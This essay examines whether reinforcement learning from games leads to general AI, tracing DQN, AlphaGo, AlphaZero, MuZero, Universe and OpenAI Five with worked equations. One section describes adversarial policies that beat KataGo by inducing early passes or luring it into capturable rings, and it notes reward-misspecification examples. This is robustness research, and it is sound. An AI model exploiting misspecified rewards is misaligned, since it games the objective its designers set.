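# Whether reinforcement learning from games and simulation is a viable route to general AI

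## Reinforcement learning and what a route to general AI would have to show

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. Between 2013 and 2019, programs trained this way mastered Atari video games, Go, chess, and the strategy games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Many researchers expected the same method to lead to general AI, a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, including tasks it wasn't built for. The largest of these game research projects then ended or shrank, and language models, which learn from human-written text, took the lead. Whether RL from games had reached its limit or had only been delayed depends on what people originally expected of it and on what would count as failure.

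### The loop of observation, action and reward

In RL, a program called the agent acts on an environment, which can be a game, a simulator or the physical world. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. One step later it receives the next observation and a reward, which is a single number. In chess the observation is the board and the action is a legal move. The usual reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end.

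*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, names two features that distinguish this kind of learning. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to find out by trying. Rewards also come late: a program that loses a chess game on move 60 may have made its mistake on move 12. Supervised learning starts from examples that a person has labelled with the correct answer. Sutton and Barto argue that for many interactive problems nobody can collect examples that are both correct and representative, and that in unfamiliar situations an agent has to learn from its own experience. Much of the case for reinforcement learning as a route to general AI is based on that argument.

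The reward defines the task, and people have to write it. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess agent only for winning, because an agent rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. Murphy's technical overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar example of a football agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing. The rules of a board game already contain a sound reward, but somebody would have to invent one for most of what people do at work.

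### Returns, policies and values

The quantity that the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. The discounted return at time t is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where each R is the reward at one step and γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ below one the sum stays finite even if the interaction never ends. A reward of 1 at every step, for example, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Murphy offers a way to read the factor: it amounts to assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction will stop at the next step.

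A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given situation if it follows a given policy from there on. In chess nearly every move earns a reward of zero, so the agent can use value estimates, but not immediate rewards, to choose between opening moves.

A corridor of three cells, adapted from an example of Murphy's, is small enough to work through by hand. The agent can step left or right. Stepping right out of the third cell ends the run with a reward of 1. Stepping left out of the first cell also ends the run, but neither that step nor any other earns a reward. The table gives the return for each step, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

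| Cell and step | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cell, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First cell, right | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Second cell, left | 0 | 0.729 | 1 |
| Second cell, right | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Third cell, left | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Third cell, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ at 0.9, the step into the goal is worth 1, the step before it 0.9, and the step before that 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Going left from the second cell adds two steps, which reduces the value from 0.9 to 0.729. The best policy is therefore to go right in every cell. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the values in the first two cells don't favour either direction. With γ at 1, turning back in the second cell doesn't reduce the value, because the agent can still reach the goal later.

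An agent that does not know the corridor has to estimate these numbers from experience. One widely used method, temporal-difference learning, adjusts the value V of a cell after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the cell the agent has left, s′ the cell it has entered, r the reward, and α a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose all values start at zero, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the agent walks straight to the right three times. The first walk changes only the third cell, to 0.5. The second walk raises the third cell to 0.75 and the second cell to 0.225. The first cell rises above zero only on the third walk, to about 0.10, while the other two reach 0.45 and 0.875. Further walks bring the three cells towards 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The effect of the reward moves back one cell per walk, so in a long corridor the early cells stay at zero for many walks. Murphy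 describes variants that span several steps at once and so carry a final reward back faster.

### Exploration, simulators and self-play

In those three walks, the agent always went the right way. But an agent that starts in the first cell and moves at random reaches the reward in only one run out of four. In a corridor of 99 cells, it succeeds in one run out of a hundred. Researchers call such rewards sparse, and they are normal in long games and most practical tasks.

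The agent therefore has to explore, or try actions that don't currently look best. A common rule is to take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε (epsilon). With two actions and ε at 0.1, the agent takes the favoured action 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The agent misses better actions if it explores too little and wastes runs on bad ones if it explores too much. Sutton and Barto say that mathematicians have studied this dilemma for decades without resolving it.

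The most common RL methods have low sample efficiency, meaning they need a lot of experience to reach a given level of skill. Murphy points out that this is a problem wherever interaction with the real world is expensive. The usual remedy is a simulator, software that computes what happens after each action, so that an agent can make far more attempts than a physical robot could and can fail without breaking anything. Relatedly, an agent can learn a world model, its own prediction of what its actions will lead to, and practise inside that.

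An agent also cannot keep a separate value for every situation, as it could in the corridor. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on RL and games whose preface dates from 2020, estimates that backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions and Go about 10¹⁷⁰. A neural network avoids this problem by giving similar values to similar positions. Murphy distinguishes two kinds of generalisation that such a network may need, across situations within one environment and across environments, as when software generates a new level of a video game for every run. An agent that is excellent at the first kind can still fail completely at the second.

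In games for two or more players, the agent also needs an opponent. Self-play provides one by using copies or earlier versions of the agent. An early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed around 1992. Its network started with random weights, so its first games were random, and it improved by playing against itself. According to Plaat, it reached the level of an intermediate human player with only the raw board as input, and world-championship class once Tesauro had added hand-crafted heuristics and a simple search. In self-play the opponent is about the right strength at every stage, so the games progress naturally from easy to hard. Self-play also lets an agent learn from scratch, starting from random behaviour and using no human examples, as AlphaZero later did in Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

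### Why researchers chose games

Games remove several of these difficulties. Their rules fix the possible actions and when play ends, whereas preparing a meal has no fixed set of actions or end point. Each game ends with a clear score. Chess and similar games also have Elo ratings, a scale computed from the results of games between pairs of players. Plaat puts a chess beginner at about 800 on this scale, a mid-level player at 1600 and a professional at 2400. A computer can easily repeat a game millions of times. Games also have human champions, so anybody can understand what a win against one means.

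In 1965, the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called chess the fruit fly of artificial intelligence. Geneticists study fruit flies because they breed quickly, and they hope that the results hold for other species. The hope for games was similar. But as Plaat describes, spectators wrongly assume that a program that plays superb Go is clever at other things, because a person who plays that well probably is. AlphaZero used nearly the same design for three games, but training produced a separate specialist for each, and the network trained on Go cannot play chess.

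### Pretraining as the rival source of general skill

Language models instead acquire their breadth through pretraining, in which a developer trains a large neural network to predict human-made material. For a language model, the task is to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous number of text passages. The right answer is already in the text, so this stage needs neither hand-made labels nor a reward. Since people have written down how they explain, calculate, argue and program, a network that predicts their writing well acquires some of those abilities. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, persuaded many researchers of this.

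The two approaches can also be combined. A pretrained model can serve as the starting policy for RL. Its actions are words, and it might be rewarded for correctly answering a mathematics problem. Such training uses trial and error but does not start from scratch, and it need not involve a game.

### Three claims about games and general AI

The claim that RL from games leads to general AI can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may give no support to another.

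The sufficiency claim is that RL in games and simulation is enough by itself to take an agent from random behaviour to general ability, given rich environments and enough computing power. Part of the claim's appeal is its simplicity. Sutton and Barto place RL within a return to a few general principles, after a period in which many researchers thought intelligence was a vast collection of special tricks. They also state the "reward hypothesis", that any goal can be expressed as maximising expected total reward. This is much weaker than the sufficiency claim because it concerns only how to describe a goal. An agent may have a well-described goal and never find the behaviour that reaches it, as when it moves at random in a corridor of a million cells with the reward at the far end.

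The sufficiency claim also needs to be limited to simulators that people can build and training runs they can afford, because a simulator that reproduced the entire human world, people included, would make the claim almost trivially true. An agent trained without human examples would support the limited claim if it performed well on a wide range of useful tasks outside its games.

The ingredient claim is that RL in games and simulation supplies a necessary part of a larger recipe, which may include pretraining. Researchers can test this by training the same system with and without the game stage, then checking whether more text or some other kind of practice could make up the difference. Showing that the game stage helps is not enough to show that it is necessary. Successes of RL in general may also be wrongly credited to games. If a language model improves through RL on programming problems,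 that is evidence for the value of trial and error, but little evidence for the value of training on StarCraft. The distinction is blurred, though, because a programming problem with an automatic test has a clear score and is easy to repeat, much like a game.

The test-bed claim is only that games are a good place to develop and test methods. It can be true even if nobody uses a game-playing agent for anything else, as long as the methods prove useful elsewhere. Plaat gives the modest example of Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by sampling possible continuations. Researchers developed it for Go, and it then worked well in general game playing, where a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it. This example only shows a method transferring between games, and the claim becomes interesting when methods transfer to problems outside games.

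### Telling a dead end from a setback

A line of research is a dead end if it stops improving when given more resources, or if the skills it produces don't transfer beyond the tasks used in training. It has suffered a setback if it keeps improving but lacks some ingredient, or if it loses its funding to a better approach.

One can check for improvement by plotting skill against training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training) or against the number and variety of environments. A curve can flatten because of the game rather than the method. For example, a tic-tac-toe program that never loses has no room left to improve.

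Transfer is improvement on one task caused by training on others. Researchers can measure it cleanly by giving a new task to both an experienced agent and an untrained one, then comparing how well each does and how much practice each needs. The new task can range from an unseen position in the same game, through a new level or a different game, to something that is not a game at all. Only success on tasks outside games would do much to support the sufficiency claim. No finite number of failures can prove that a skill will never transfer, so it is more informative to test whether transfer grows as the training environments become more varied.

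Funding decisions are a poor guide to either question. When a company closes a game project, its managers have seen a better use for the staff and computers, but the project's performance may still have been improving. A method with plenty of room to improve may also never be tried again because another method reached the goal first.

A flat curve on the improvement test is evidence only about the resources that people have tried so far. Plaat recalls that researchers widely regarded neural networks as too slow and too inaccurate for games, and that one student thesis after another confirmed this. Then, in 2013, graphics processors made it practical to train a network on Atari games directly from the screen image. Anyone applying the test a few years earlier would probably have recorded a dead end, although much of what was missing was computing power. This precedent is less encouraging about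 transfer, because the extra computing power produced skill at the games on which the networks trained.

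## Atari, Go and chess, 2013–2017

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built the network that learned Atari games from the screen in 2013. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) cited self-play in backgammon as its precedent and argued that two decades of faster hardware and better neural networks should take the same idea further. Over the next four years, DeepMind extended that idea to Go, chess and shogi, with less human help at each step.

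### Deep Q-learning

DeepMind's method was deep Q-learning, and its network was the deep Q-network, or DQN. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The numbers in the corridor table above are Q-values. An agent that knows them all can simply take the action with the highest one. They obey a rule that makes them learnable:

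Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

The value of an action is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation s′.

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (February 2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues gave the network the four most recent screen images, since a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The network outputs one Q-value for each joystick action. The agent explores by acting at random with probability ε, which falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

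After each action the program stores a record of the screen, the action, the reward and the next screen. To train the network, it draws 32 records at random and computes an update target for each:

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s, a; θ))². Suppose the agent is playing Breakout, in which a bouncing ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and has just hit a brick for a reward of 1. The network's estimate for that action was 2, and its estimate for the best action on the next screen is 1.5. With γ at 0.99, the setting Mnih and colleagues used, the target y is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so training raises the estimate from 2 towards 2.485.

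The target is partly a guess, which can make training a neural network unstable or cause its estimates to diverge. DQN has two safeguards, a replay memory and a target network. The replay memory holds the last million frames, and drawing from it at random breaks up runs of nearly identical screens. It also keeps the agent's current behaviour from dominating its training data. For example, an agent that favours moving left might otherwise see little except the left side of the screen. The target network is an older copy of the weights, written θ⁻ above, which the program updates only at intervals. Without it, raising the estimated value of one screen tends to raise the value of the similar screen that follows, and therefore the target too, so the estimates can keep rising. In Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, the DQN researchers report that performance dropped severely when they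 switched the replay memory off.

Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on 49 Atari games. On a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%, it scored above 75% on 29 of them, and it beat the best earlier RL methods on 43. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball would bounce behind the bricks and destroy many of them. The design and settings were the same for every game, but each game had its own network, trained from scratch. The experiment therefore showed that one learning method could acquire many skills, but it did not test whether one agent could retain them all or use one to learn another.

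Each DQN network also needed about 38 days of play, more than 400 times as long as the human tester's practice of about two hours per game. The tester, however, had a lifetime of other experience to draw on.

DQN did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Gravitar. In Montezuma's Revenge the player has to get past ladders, a rope and a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring any points, and random actions almost never get that far. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) reintroduced human experience to deal with sparse rewards. They started practice runs from points that human players had reached, and made substantial progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

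### AlphaGo's use of human games

In Go the main obstacle was the number of possible continuations. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives typical figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with about 35 and 80 for chess. The program it describes, AlphaGo, reduced the search with two kinds of network. A policy network proposed a few plausible moves, and a value network estimated who would win from a position, so the program didn't have to look ahead to the end of the game.

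The DeepMind team first trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. It predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with a previous best of 44.4%. A copy of this network then learned by playing against earlier versions of itself, and went on to beat the original in more than 80% of games. The team trained the value network on 30 million positions from this self-play, taking each from a different game because a network trained on whole games had memorised their outcomes.

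The policy network trained only on human games worked better inside the search than the stronger network trained further through self-play. Silver and colleagues suspected this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL had concentrated on the single best one.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

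### Go without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which no longer used human games. Its single network takes a position s and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Both outputs are useless at first because the weights are random, and training improves them by repeating one cycle.

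For every move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the tree of continuations examined so far. At each position along the way it takes the move with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, P(s, a) is the probability the network gave the move, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. The second term is larger for moves that the network rated as probable and that few simulations have tried.

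Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3, and c is 1. After 25 simulations, the search has tried A 21 times with an average value of 0.1, and B four times with an average of 0.3. A's score is 0.1 + 0.7 × 5/22, or about 0.26, and B's is 0.3 + 0.3 × 5/5, or 0.6, so the next simulation tries B. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the averages of all the moves that led there.

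Once the simulations are finished, the program turns the visit counts into improved move probabilities, π, and uses them to choose its move. If A ended with 400 visits and B with 1,200, then π is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The search has reversed the network's preference. When the game is over, the program records the result z for each position, from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. It then trains the network to reduce the loss

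l = (z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second, which sums π × log p over all moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The third keeps the weights small to prevent the network from memorising its games. If v was 0.2 in the example and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second is about 0.99, and would fall to about 0.56 if the network had proposed 0.25 and 0.75. The better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

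The first run of AlphaGo Zero lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it beat that version by 100 games to none. It played on a single machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while the earlier version used 48. A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same basic method but had first been trained on human games.

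A network with the same design as the self-taught one, but trained only to predict expert human moves, was better at predicting those moves. Yet the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. In this domain, human examples helped at first but later limited how well the network played.

AlphaGo Zero still used the rules of Go to work out the position after every imagined move and to score finished games. It also exploited the fact that a Go board can be rotated or reflected. The trained program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, and the lower rating was slightly below that of the version that had played Fan Hui. Much of its strength therefore depended on having an exact simulator while it played, which isn't available for most practical tasks.

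### From Go to chess, shogi and Atari

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero without the features specific to Go. AlphaZero allows for draws and doesn't use the symmetries of the board. It also updates one network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero kept its best network until a new one won more than 55% of the games between them. For each of the three games, chess, shogi and Go, 5,000 of Google's chips generated self-play games and another 64 trained the network.

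The preliminary matches in 2017 allowed one minute per move. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a longer evaluation in which each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and the chess program Stockfish ran on the hardware used in its world championship. Chess.com reported the 2017 chess score in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*.

| Game | Self-play games, 2017 | Training time, 2017 | Result over 100 games, 2017 | Result in 2018 |
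|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo | won 91.2% against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero | won 61% against AlphaGo Zero, after 13 days of training |

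AlphaZero beat Stockfish in their 2017 match while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its network was far better at choosing which lines to examine. Plaat calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. The algorithm can fairly be called general, because it needs only a way to generate legal moves and check the final result, and DeepMind later adapted it to mathematical proof in AlphaProof. But each of the three trained players could play only the game it was trained on, which was chess, shogi or Go.

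MuZero, in 2019, dealt with the dependence on known rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator inside the search with a world model made of three learned functions. The first turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined action and outputs the next hidden state and the reward. The third reads move probabilities and a value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. During training, the program takes a stretch of real play, runs the model five steps ahead along the actions that the agent actually took, and corrects its forecasts at each step:

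loss = Σₖ [reward error + value error + policy error] + λ‖θ‖²

This loss does not require the hidden state to resemble the screen, so the model can ignore a decorative background and keep only what affects rewards and decisions. Planning this way takes much less computation than predicting every pixel.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games, with a median human-normalized score of 2,041%. That took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to reuse old experience reached 731% with 200 million frames, about 38 days of play, as much as DQN had used to reach much lower scores.

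MuZero's learned model was a less complete substitute for a simulator in Atari than in Go. More search kept improving its play in Go, but in Atari the gains were small and levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues thought might be due to inaccuracies in the model. MuZero didn't plan with the real rules, but it still needed a real simulator for training, because it learned its model from an enormous number of games played in one.

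### Universe and the hopes for general AI

On 5 December 2016, nine months after the Lee Sedol match, OpenAI released *Universe*, a software platform meant to take RL beyond games. An agent saw the pixels of a computer screen and controlled a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle it could practise on any program a person can use. The first release had about a thousand environments. Most were simple browser games, and the rest included Atari games and 80 small web tasks, such as clicking a particular button or replying to a message in a mock email program. OpenAI was also working on tasks such as booking a flight.

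OpenAI argued that an agent trained on the wide range of tasks in Universe might build up knowledge of the world and problem-solving strategies that it could reuse on new tasks. It pointed out that AlphaGo could do nothing sensible outside Go, and blamed the practice of starting every agent from scratch. OpenAI wrote that an agent able to use its past experience to master unfamiliar, difficult environments quickly would be "a major step towards general intelligence".

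Two of the difficulties appeared in the early results. Only 100 of the 1,000 browser games came with a reward function, and to add rewards to more of them OpenAI had to build a system that read the score off the screen. Some web tasks were too hard to explore by trial and error, and agents solved them only by imitating human demonstrations. But RL worked well on fast games with frequent rewards. An agent learned a sped-up version of Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored only −11.

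OpenAI later withdrew support for Universe and directed users to Gym Retro, a narrower library of old console games. Training on games had not yet carried over to general computer use. This is only weak evidence against the idea behind Universe, because its agents also had to run in real time and cope with network delays, which slowed the collection of experience.

Still, serious researchers had high expectations at the time. Clark (2016), an OpenAI employee, argued in the newsletter *OpenAI reveals its Universe, DeepMind figures out catastrophic forgetting* that environments and computation were becoming strategically more important than fixed datasets. After AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind (2017) described superhuman performance "with no human input" as a long-standing ambition of AI research, since human knowledge can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable. The computer scientist Satinder Singh,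 quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), thought the result suggested that RL systems could perform much better than those relying on human expertise.

Together, these views amounted to a forecast that human data would matter less and less, and that a wider range of environments would provide the generality that single games lacked. The Go experiments supported the first part for a game with exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice. There was little evidence for or against the second part, and some of it was discouraging. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to measure intelligence, told Scientific American (2016) that networks which had learned to navigate a 3D maze were "completely lost" if somebody changed its colour. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind called AlphaZero an important step towards general-purpose learning, but acknowledged that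 highly skilled AI systems often failed when a task changed even slightly.

### How simple strategies beat superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues later showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that such failures could occur within Go itself. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary therefore learned to exploit this one player and did not need to become good at Go.

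The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while that could still change the result, and trained a second adversary against the repaired version.

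This adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounded it. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the stones. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of the games. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

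Amateurs can easily beat the adversary, the program trained to defeat KataGo, so it hadn't found a better way to play Go. People can learn its strategy, which involves capturing a ring of stones, and use it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs. In theory, idealised self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Practical self-play falls short, probably because a program that never builds or attacks such rings gets little practice at judging them. KataGo's high rating therefore measured its strength against opponents that play in familiar ways. It still misjudged some captures, which are among the first things a beginner learns, and more search did not fix the problem.

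KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new ring-building adversary then won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 simulations per move. The developer added positions from that attack too, and the researchers trained another adversary, which won 56% against the May 2024 version even at 65,536 simulations per move. These win rates are lower than against the undefended program, so the extra training probably made attacks harder to find. But each defence covered mainly the shapes in its training examples, and the new attacks used rings of a somewhat different shape, which a human player could handle easily.

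## Dota 2 and StarCraft II, 2018–2019

The largest game projects came after AlphaZero. OpenAI began the main training run of OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 program, in June 2018, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) introduced a StarCraft II program of the same name the following January. AlphaZero had played games that end within a few hundred moves and let both sides see the whole board. The new projects tested whether trial and error would also work in games that take thousands of decisions and hide much of the map. OpenAI (2018) hoped that systems able to solve such games would be "highly general, with applications outside of games".

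In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and collects gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. In StarCraft II, usually two players compete, each gathering resources, building a base and commanding an army. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. In both games, players see only what is near their own units and buildings, so they have to guess what the opponent is preparing.

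*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) compares the size of Dota 2 with that of board games such as Go. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) gives corresponding figures for StarCraft II.

| Game | Typical length | Options at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 150 moves | about 250 |
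| Dota 2 | 20,000 steps | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero |
| StarCraft II | thousands of actions | about 10²⁶ |

Neither program searched ahead as AlphaZero did. Each had a neural network that chose actions directly.

### Proximal policy optimisation

OpenAI Five learned by a policy gradient method, which adjusts the probability of each action instead of estimating a value for every action as DQN does. After a stretch of play, the program computed an advantage for each action it had taken, which measured how much better the result was than the value function had predicted. Training made actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

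The difficulty is how far to go. The advantages come from games that a slightly older policy played, and they are a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently. An oversized step can ruin a policy, which then has to learn from its own bad games. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI, removes the incentive for oversized steps. It compares the new probability of an action with the old one,

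r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

and maximises the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range. OpenAI Five used an ε of 0.2, so if the old policy chose an action with probability 0.10, the function clips the ratio when the new policy's probability is below 0.08 or above 0.12.

| Advantage | New probability | r | r × A | Clipped r × A | Objective |
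|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| +2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| −2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

Raising the good action's probability from 0.12 to 0.15 gains nothing, so this batch provides no incentive to raise it past 0.12. Cutting the bad action's probability below 0.08 also gains nothing. The formula takes the minimum so that the full penalty still applies when an update makes a bad action more likely, as in the last row. The penalty there is −3.0, which pushes the probability back down.

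Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping set at 0.2. It fell to −0.39 without clipping, mainly because the policy did far worse than random on one task. Adding PPO to a standard policy gradient program takes only a few lines of code, and researchers kept using it long after the Dota project ended. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from the clipped objective.

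### Rewards, self-play and the scale of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five's network had about 159 million weights and a memory that carried information from one step to the next. Five copies ran at once, one for each hero. They received about 16,000 numbers describing things such as positions and health instead of images of the screen, because drawing the screen for every training game would have multiplied the computation needed.

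If an agent had been rewarded only for the final result, it would have had to work out which of 20,000 steps mattered. The OpenAI team therefore used its knowledge of the game to write a shaped reward, which also gives points for intermediate achievements. A win was worth 5 points to each hero on the team, a destroyed tower between 2.25 and 4.5, and each unit of gold 0.006. A hero that died lost 1 point. The program subtracted the enemy team's average reward so that the two sides could not both gain from the same events. Since heroes grow stronger and collect more as a game goes on, it also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. A tower worth 2.25 at the start was worth about 0.49 after half an hour.

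A setting called team spirit, τ, controlled how far heroes shared their rewards:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns 1 point and its four teammates earn nothing, a τ of 0.3 gives that hero 0.76 and the others 0.06 each. With τ at 1, each of the five gets 0.2. Berner and colleagues started with a low τ, so that each hero got clear feedback on its own fighting, and later raised it to 1.

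The agents began with random weights and wandered aimlessly around the map. They played 80% of their games against the current version of themselves and 20% against older versions, which kept them from forgetting how to beat earlier strategies. Roshan, a powerful creature at a fixed spot on the map, killed weak agents so reliably that they learned never to approach it. The team therefore randomized Roshan's health during training, so agents sometimes found it easy to kill and learned that it was worth attacking.

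OpenAI's team also simplified the problem. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the team banned a few items that let a player control several units. Hand-written rules controlled item purchases, the order in which a hero's abilities improved, and the courier that delivers items.

By April 2019, OpenAI's agent had trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, and had played about 45,000 years of Dota (OpenAI, 2019). Berner and colleagues put its training compute at 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations, excluding the computing used to run the games. The game's publisher kept changing the rules, and the team transplanted the trained weights into a modified network more than 20 times instead of starting again. The team later trained a new agent from scratch on the final setup, which took two months and a fifth of the compute. The new agent won over 98% of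 games against the original and was still improving when training stopped.

### Long-term planning without a new algorithm

OpenAI had expected to need a different kind of algorithm from PPO. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, explained in GameDaily's *Games Pushing AI to New Heights* that people planning a career don't think about each day, and people planning a day don't think about each movement. Many researchers thought an RL program would likewise need a hierarchy, with one part setting goals and another carrying them out. PPO picks one action at a time without such a hierarchy, about seven times a second in this case.

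The team mostly changed scale and the discount factor. They raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training, which increased the delay at which a reward loses half its value from 46 seconds to five minutes. The longest such half-life in the original PPO experiments was half a second. Berner and colleagues later continued training a skilled agent with different time horizons. Longer horizons produced higher win rates up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller.

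OpenAI's Dota 2 agents repeatedly gave up their own safer side of the map to take control of the enemy's. The professional commentator Blitz said he had learned this tactic only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him about it. OpenAI concluded that researchers, including its own, had underestimated existing algorithms.

The shaped reward narrows that conclusion, because gold and towers earn rewards long before the end of a game and so break a long plan into shorter ones. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded an agent only for winning. It reached 155 on a skill scale where random play scores 0, a simple scripted program about 105, and the version that played the world champions 254. A gap of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of games. An agent could therefore learn a good deal from wins alone, but more slowly, and nobody tested whether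 it could reach championship level that way.

### The world champions and the public

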